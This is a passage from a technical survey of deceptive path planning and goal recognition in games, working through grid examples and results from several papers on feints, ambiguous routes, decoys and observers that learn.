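To keep feinting, an agent has to be unpredictable. If it feints on a random half of its trips and is honest on the rest, the opponent learns nothing from the direction it leans. Its trips then average 15 moves before any block, and the opponent blocks the right goal half the time, which raises the average to 18. That is better than 20 or 22 but still worse than row 0. No plan can average less than 17 against an opponent who knows the plan, because every trip takes at least 14 moves and the opponent can guess right half the time by tossing a coin.

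Random choice becomes more useful when the map has no shortest route that is also ambiguous. Suppose a wall fills row 0 from column 1 to column 9, and the opponent must choose a goal to block after seeing only which side of the wall the agent takes. The trip to (10,4) takes 14 moves above the wall and 16 below it. Once blocking is counted, the total is 20 for an agent that always takes the near side, 22 for one that always takes the far side, and 18 on average for one that picks a side at random.

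The agent could also get an average of 18 by always going below the wall, whichever goal it wants. It would then travel 16 moves to one goal and 14 to the other, and the opponent would again have to guess. So the agent only needs a route that doesn't depend on its goal, and picking a route at random is one way to get this.

The row −1 route beats 17 only because the opponent is mistaken about the agent. Karabag, Milzman and Topcu (2025), in *Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness*, study the same kind of gain in games where one player can't observe everything and has to choose what to look at. In one example, a defender guarding a line watches the attacker's vertical position and misses its sideways moves. They show that if the attacker departs from its expected behaviour in this way, it can only improve on the result it could have guaranteed itself. The gain lasts only while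 the defender keeps its wrong model.

### Weighing distance against early discovery

In the blocking example the opponent acts once. Ang, Chan and colleagues, in *Game-theoretic Goal Recognition Models with Applications to Security Domains*, consider one who acts at every step. An attacker moves across a map towards one of several targets, and the observer repeatedly picks a target to protect. The attacker can't see these choices. At each step the attacker loses d, plus a further q if the observer has picked the target the attacker is heading for, and the observer gains the same amount.

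An observer who considered the attacker's whole history would have far too many strategies to compare. Ang and colleagues therefore let its choice depend only on the attacker's current position, though the choice can still be random. A linear program then finds the probabilities that guarantee the observer the best average result. The attacker's best reply is a shortest path on a map where each move costs

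d + q × (probability that the observer is protecting the real target)

For example, suppose d is 1 and q is 2. A 14-move route on which the observer is right half the time costs 14 × 2 = 28. A 16-move route on which it is right a fifth of the time costs 16 × 1.4 = 22.4, so the attacker should take the longer route. But an observer who expects this will protect the target more often along that route, which reduces its advantage. At the solution, neither side can gain by changing its strategy.

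In their example with two equally likely targets, q was 10 and the observer scored 30.0 on average, or three correct guesses per attack. When the observer could also put a penalty of 10 on any three connections, the best choice raised the score to 43.3, and a quicker method that chose the connections one at a time raised it to 40.0.

However, d was 0 in all the experiments, so a longer path harmed the attacker only by adding chances of discovery. The results show how much exposure harms an attacker, but not how much farther an attacker should travel to avoid it. They also don't settle whether an observer who used the full history could do better than one who looks only at the current position.

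### A reward that depends on the opponent's belief

*Deception in Optimal Control* (Ornik and Topcu, 2018) makes the agent's reward depend directly on the opponent's belief. In one example, robbers on a grid want to reach one of three banks and stay there. For each step at their real target, they earn 10 if the police believe they are targeting another bank and lose 10 if the police have guessed right. They earn nothing anywhere else.

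At any time, the police believe that one particular bank is the robbers' target. After each move, they have a 90% chance of keeping that belief. Otherwise they switch to a bank that the robbers have just approached or reached, choosing at random if there are several. If the robbers stay at their target, the police therefore take about ten steps on average to discover them.

Ornik and Topcu plan against this opponent by treating the robbers' position and the police's current belief as a single state of a Markov decision process. A move can then be worthwhile because it changes the police's belief, even if it takes the robbers away from the money. Standard methods find the best policy as long as the next belief depends only on the current state and move.

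Robbers who go straight to the bank and stay there lose nearly 10 per step over a long run, the worst result possible. Under the best deceptive policy, they stay at the bank until the police realise it is the target, walk towards another bank until the police believe that one is the target, and then come back. This earns them about 3.9 per step. Without any police they would earn almost 10, so the police reduce their reward by about 61% even when the robbers deceive them as well as possible.

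The robbers can plan reasonably well without knowing everything about the police. They still earn about 3.5 if they know only that the chance of the police changing their belief is between 5% and 20% per step. They do worse if they can't tell what the police currently believe. They also earn much less if they can't visit either decoy bank, but banning just one makes almost no difference because they can feint towards the other.

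Ornik and Topcu acknowledge that the police in their model fall for the same trick repeatedly. Police who remembered the first robbery would be unlikely to believe the second feint, so the 3.9 per step that the robbers earn is not a reliable estimate of what they could earn against an opponent who learns.

### Choosing where to put the obstacle

An opponent's actions matter more to an agent than the beliefs behind them. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* builds those actions into the planner. The planner first calculates the cost of reaching each possible goal with each possible obstacle in place. The opponent then chooses the obstacle that gives the highest average cost, weighting each goal by its current probability.

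The planner can minimise either the harm that the opponent expects its best obstacle to do or the harm that this obstacle will actually do to the agent. In the blocking example, the opponent at (9,0) expects to add 3 steps and does add 3 on average. At (10,−1), it expects to add 0.88 × 6 = 5.3 steps but adds none, because it blocks the wrong goal. Minimising the harm the opponent expects therefore leads to the ambiguous route, while minimising the actual harm leads to the feint.

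This also shows that an agent can waste effort strengthening the opponent's false belief. The opponent blocks the decoy as soon as it looks slightly more likely than the real goal, so a 51% belief in the decoy protects the agent as well as a 99% belief. On the grid, going down to row −1 is enough, and going to row −2 would add two moves without protecting the agent any better.

*Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* compares such planners with Savas and colleagues' planner, which was designed for an observer who only watches. On one map, the older planner made detours because of decoys whose routes the opponent could not obstruct. These detours lengthened the trip without changing where the opponent put its obstacle. On another map, the older planner mostly returned the shortest path, which did not mislead the opponent.

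The comparison also included a cautious planner that prepares for the worst obstacle at every point and does not try to influence the opponent. Its computation grows exponentially with the number of places where an obstacle could appear, while the new planners' computation grows linearly.

In the tests, each agent followed its plan until the opponent placed an obstacle, then took the shortest remaining route. Deception had most of its effect when the obstacle came during steps 1 to 5 on the first map and steps 19 to 30 on the second. In these periods, the new planners' total paths were generally shorter than the older exaggerating planner's, and shorter than or about as long as the cautious planner's. But the older ambiguous planner did better than the new ones late in the second period, and the older planners did better on the first map when the obstacle came after step 5.

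An agent that doesn't know when its opponent will act can't count on these savings. The planner also values each obstacle by what it would add to a whole trip from the start, even after the agent has passed it. The opponent acts on its guess but still forms its beliefs naively.

### When both sides expect deception

Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Path Planning: A Bayesian Game Approach*, do not assume a naive observer. An attacker travels to one of two goals, and only the attacker knows which. For each unit of time the attacker travels, the defender receives one unit of resources and must permanently assign it to one of the goals. The attacker wants as few resources as possible at its real goal when it arrives. It incurs no separate penalty for distance, but a longer trip gives the defender more resources to assign.

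On the open grid, an attacker who takes an honest route meets 14 units. If the attacker takes row 0, a defender who has to guess puts an average of 5 of the first 10 units at the real goal and then all of the last 4, for a total of 9. If the attacker takes row −1, a naive defender puts only about 4.5 units at the real goal, but a defender who knows that the attacker always feints puts all 16 there.

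Rostobaya and colleagues look for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy and the defender's beliefs follow by Bayes' rule from what the attacker actually does. Searching every possible history would take too long, so they start from a simple rule for the defender and build the attacker's strategy around it.

The defender tracks the closest the attacker has come to the likelier goal. If a move brings the attacker closer than before, the defender puts a unit at the likelier goal. Otherwise, it puts the unit at the other goal. If a move makes only partial progress, the defender chooses between the goals at random, with a probability that matches the share of progress. An attacker heading for the likelier goal on the open grid has to make 14 units of new progress, so it meets 14 units whether it goes straight there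 or takes deceptive detours.

An attacker benefits when it is heading for the less likely goal. If it walks along row 0, its first ten moves all count as progress towards the other goal, so the defender puts ten units there and only the last four at the real goal. If the two goals are equally likely, the average at the real goal is (14 + 4)/2 = 9, the same as for a defender who guesses while the attacker walks along row 0. Neither side can improve on this, so the ambiguous route, which adds no moves, is also the best route against a fully strategic opponent. It reduces the resources at the real goal by 36%.

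When the goals are unequal or the obstacles awkward, the attacker may have to choose its route at random. In one example on a 10-by-10 grid, the likelier goal has a 60% probability. An attacker bound for it takes a shortest path a third of the time, and otherwise follows the route to the other goal before turning off. Out of 100 attackers, 60 want the likelier goal, and 40 of those join the 40 who want the other one. A defender who sees an attacker on the shared route then has no reason to favour either goal. The defender would favour the likelier goal if all 60 took that route, and would know the attacker wanted the other goal if none of them did.

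The attacker heading for the likelier goal meets 15 units on average, the same as if it had been honest. The overall average is 11.4, so the other attacker must meet only 6. When Rostobaya and colleagues replaced this defender with one who formed beliefs naively, the overall average fell to 11.0. The naive defender did much better against one kind of attacker and much worse against the other, so the average changed little. The comparison probably understates the danger of being naive, because the attackers kept the strategy designed for a clever defender. Attackers who knew the defender was naive could have chosen routes to exploit it.

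They also compared strategies on random 20-by-20 maps, 200 at each obstacle density up to 40%. Against the equilibrium defender, ambiguity worked better than exaggeration, though both did worse than the equilibrium strategy. More obstacles reduced the average benefit of deception but made it vary more from map to map, because some obstacles keep the routes together for longer and others split them early. From some starting points, deception gained nothing, so the best strategy was to go straight to the goal.

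Pan, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games*, reverse the roles by making the defender the deceiver. The defender knows which of two assets is real and can reinforce either one at each step, while an attacker watches and decides where to go. The defender earns 1 for each unit placed at the real asset before the attacker arrives at either one, and loses 25 if the attacker reaches the real one. It therefore gives up reward whenever it reinforces the decoy to deceive the attacker.

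On a 4-by-4 grid, the attacker initially believes there is a 20% chance that the first of two assets is real and the second is a decoy. The defender puts its first unit at the decoy 29% of the time if the first asset is real, and 16% of the time if the second is. An attacker who sees the first asset reinforced therefore raises its estimate of the chance that it is real to 53%. The defender can keep the estimate at 53% until the attacker reaches a fork, where it makes both directions look equally good.

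The defender averages −16.68, which is 19% better than the −20.6 it gets if the attacker knows which asset is real. The linear program includes no bonus for deceiving, so the defender puts resources on the decoy only because this improves its overall result.

A defender who always reinforces the real asset also scores −16.68 if the attacker keeps to its equilibrium strategy. But the defender's first move then reveals the asset, and an attacker who notices can push the score down to −20.6. Similarly, an attacker who always heads for the likelier asset does no worse than the equilibrium attacker at first, but a defender who recognises the habit can raise its own score to −16. Random choices bring neither side an immediate gain, but they prevent opponents from exploiting a habit.

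### An observer who learns from every trip

In these games, the opponent already knows the agent's strategy. A real opponent usually has to learn it, and the agent may benefit in the meantime.

Suppose that the opponent in the blocking example remembers ten earlier trips, all to the goal that the agent had leaned towards, and assumes that the agent will do whatever it has done most often. The agent now feints on every trip. For the first ten trips, the opponent blocks the wrong goal and the agent needs 16 moves each time. On the eleventh trip the record is even, so the opponent tosses a coin and the agent takes 19 moves on average. After that it takes 22 moves per trip. By the end of the thirteenth trip it has made an average total of 223 moves, two more than if it had walked along row 0 every time.

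An agent that knows the opponent's record can change its habits before the opponent does. When the record is even, it takes the honest route, which averages 17 moves and makes the opponent expect honesty again. It then feints, which takes 16 moves. The two trips average 16.5 moves, only half a move less than row 0, and one mistake about the record could cancel the gain from several trips.

Cao and colleagues tested this kind of contest over 400 trips. Their observer is a neural network that processes the route in order, so it can use the agent's earlier moves as well as its current position. They first trained it on honest shortest paths. On each trip, it predicted the goal from roughly the first half of the route. After each trip, they updated it once using the full route and the real goal.

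Strategies that didn't change gradually lost their effect. The ambiguity model, which favours moves that leave the observer uncertain, did well at first because the observer had seen only honest routes. But its routes hardly varied, so the observer learned which beginnings went with which goal. By the last trip, the observer recognised the real goal early on. In Dragan and colleagues' experiments with people, exaggeration had lost its advantage by the sixth movement.

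Ambiguity fails here because a route that looks ambiguous to a naive observer can still be one the agent takes only when it has a particular goal. After seeing the route a few times, the observer can infer the goal from it as reliably as from a direct path. Walking along row 0 doesn't reveal the goal as long as the agent also does so on trips to (10,−4).

An agent that changed its behaviour after every trip also fell behind the observer, because it was always responding to the observer's last guess. Cao and colleagues therefore added a second, slower adjustment. After every two trips, their program uses what happened on both to change the starting point from which the agent adapts. This agent kept the observer's belief in the real goal lower than any other agent did, and its routes became more varied over time. Its paths were somewhat longer as a result, partly because it never stopped exploring.

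They argue that the slower adjustment lets the agent anticipate how the observer will learn. Their mathematical argument relies on a second-order term, which accounts for how the agent's route changes the observer's next adjustment. To save computing time, however, the program they tested uses a first-order approximation, so the experiments don't confirm that anticipation made the difference. After each trip, the observer also told the agent how likely it had thought each goal was, an advantage few real agents would have.

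The paper is also unclear about whether the real goal changed between trips. One passage describes drawing a new goal for every trip, but another describes choosing the start and goal once per run. If the goal stayed the same, the observer could have learned where the agent always goes, which no choice of route can hide for long.

Cao and colleagues ran a pirate test like Lewis and Miller's, in which the observer acted on its guesses, using agents and observers that had been through 50, 200 and 400 trips together. The capture rate rose with experience for every agent, but most slowly for the best one, which used the two-level adjustment. Longer and more varied routes slowed the observer's progress but did not stop it.

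### Which of the earlier results still hold

The result that holds up best is that an agent can hide its goal without a detour while it is on a stretch of route that it would take to any of several goals. Neither suspicion nor experience helps an opponent there. The map also still matters, since obstacles could help or hinder the deceiver on Rostobaya and colleagues' random maps too, where the defender expected deception.

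Exaggerating takes just two extra moves, but they mislead only an opponent who takes the agent's movements at face value. If the opponent knows that the agent exaggerates, the extra moves make the trip worse than an honest one.

Masters and Sardina's figure of 15% is still correct as a measure of distance, but the goal is no longer guaranteed to stay hidden, because an opponent who has their program could run it for each goal and see which result matches the agent's route. The same doubt applies to the network experiment in which deception took less than 2% of the reward, because the opponent there assumed the agents were behaving honestly when it inferred their rewards.

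Some of the higher-cost methods allow for a suspicious opponent. The guarantees of Bernardini and colleagues, Takahashi and Fukunaga, and Tsitsiklis and Xu hold even if the opponent knows the method. Their costs are therefore a better guide to the cost of hiding a goal over repeated trips than the cost of fooling a naive observer once.
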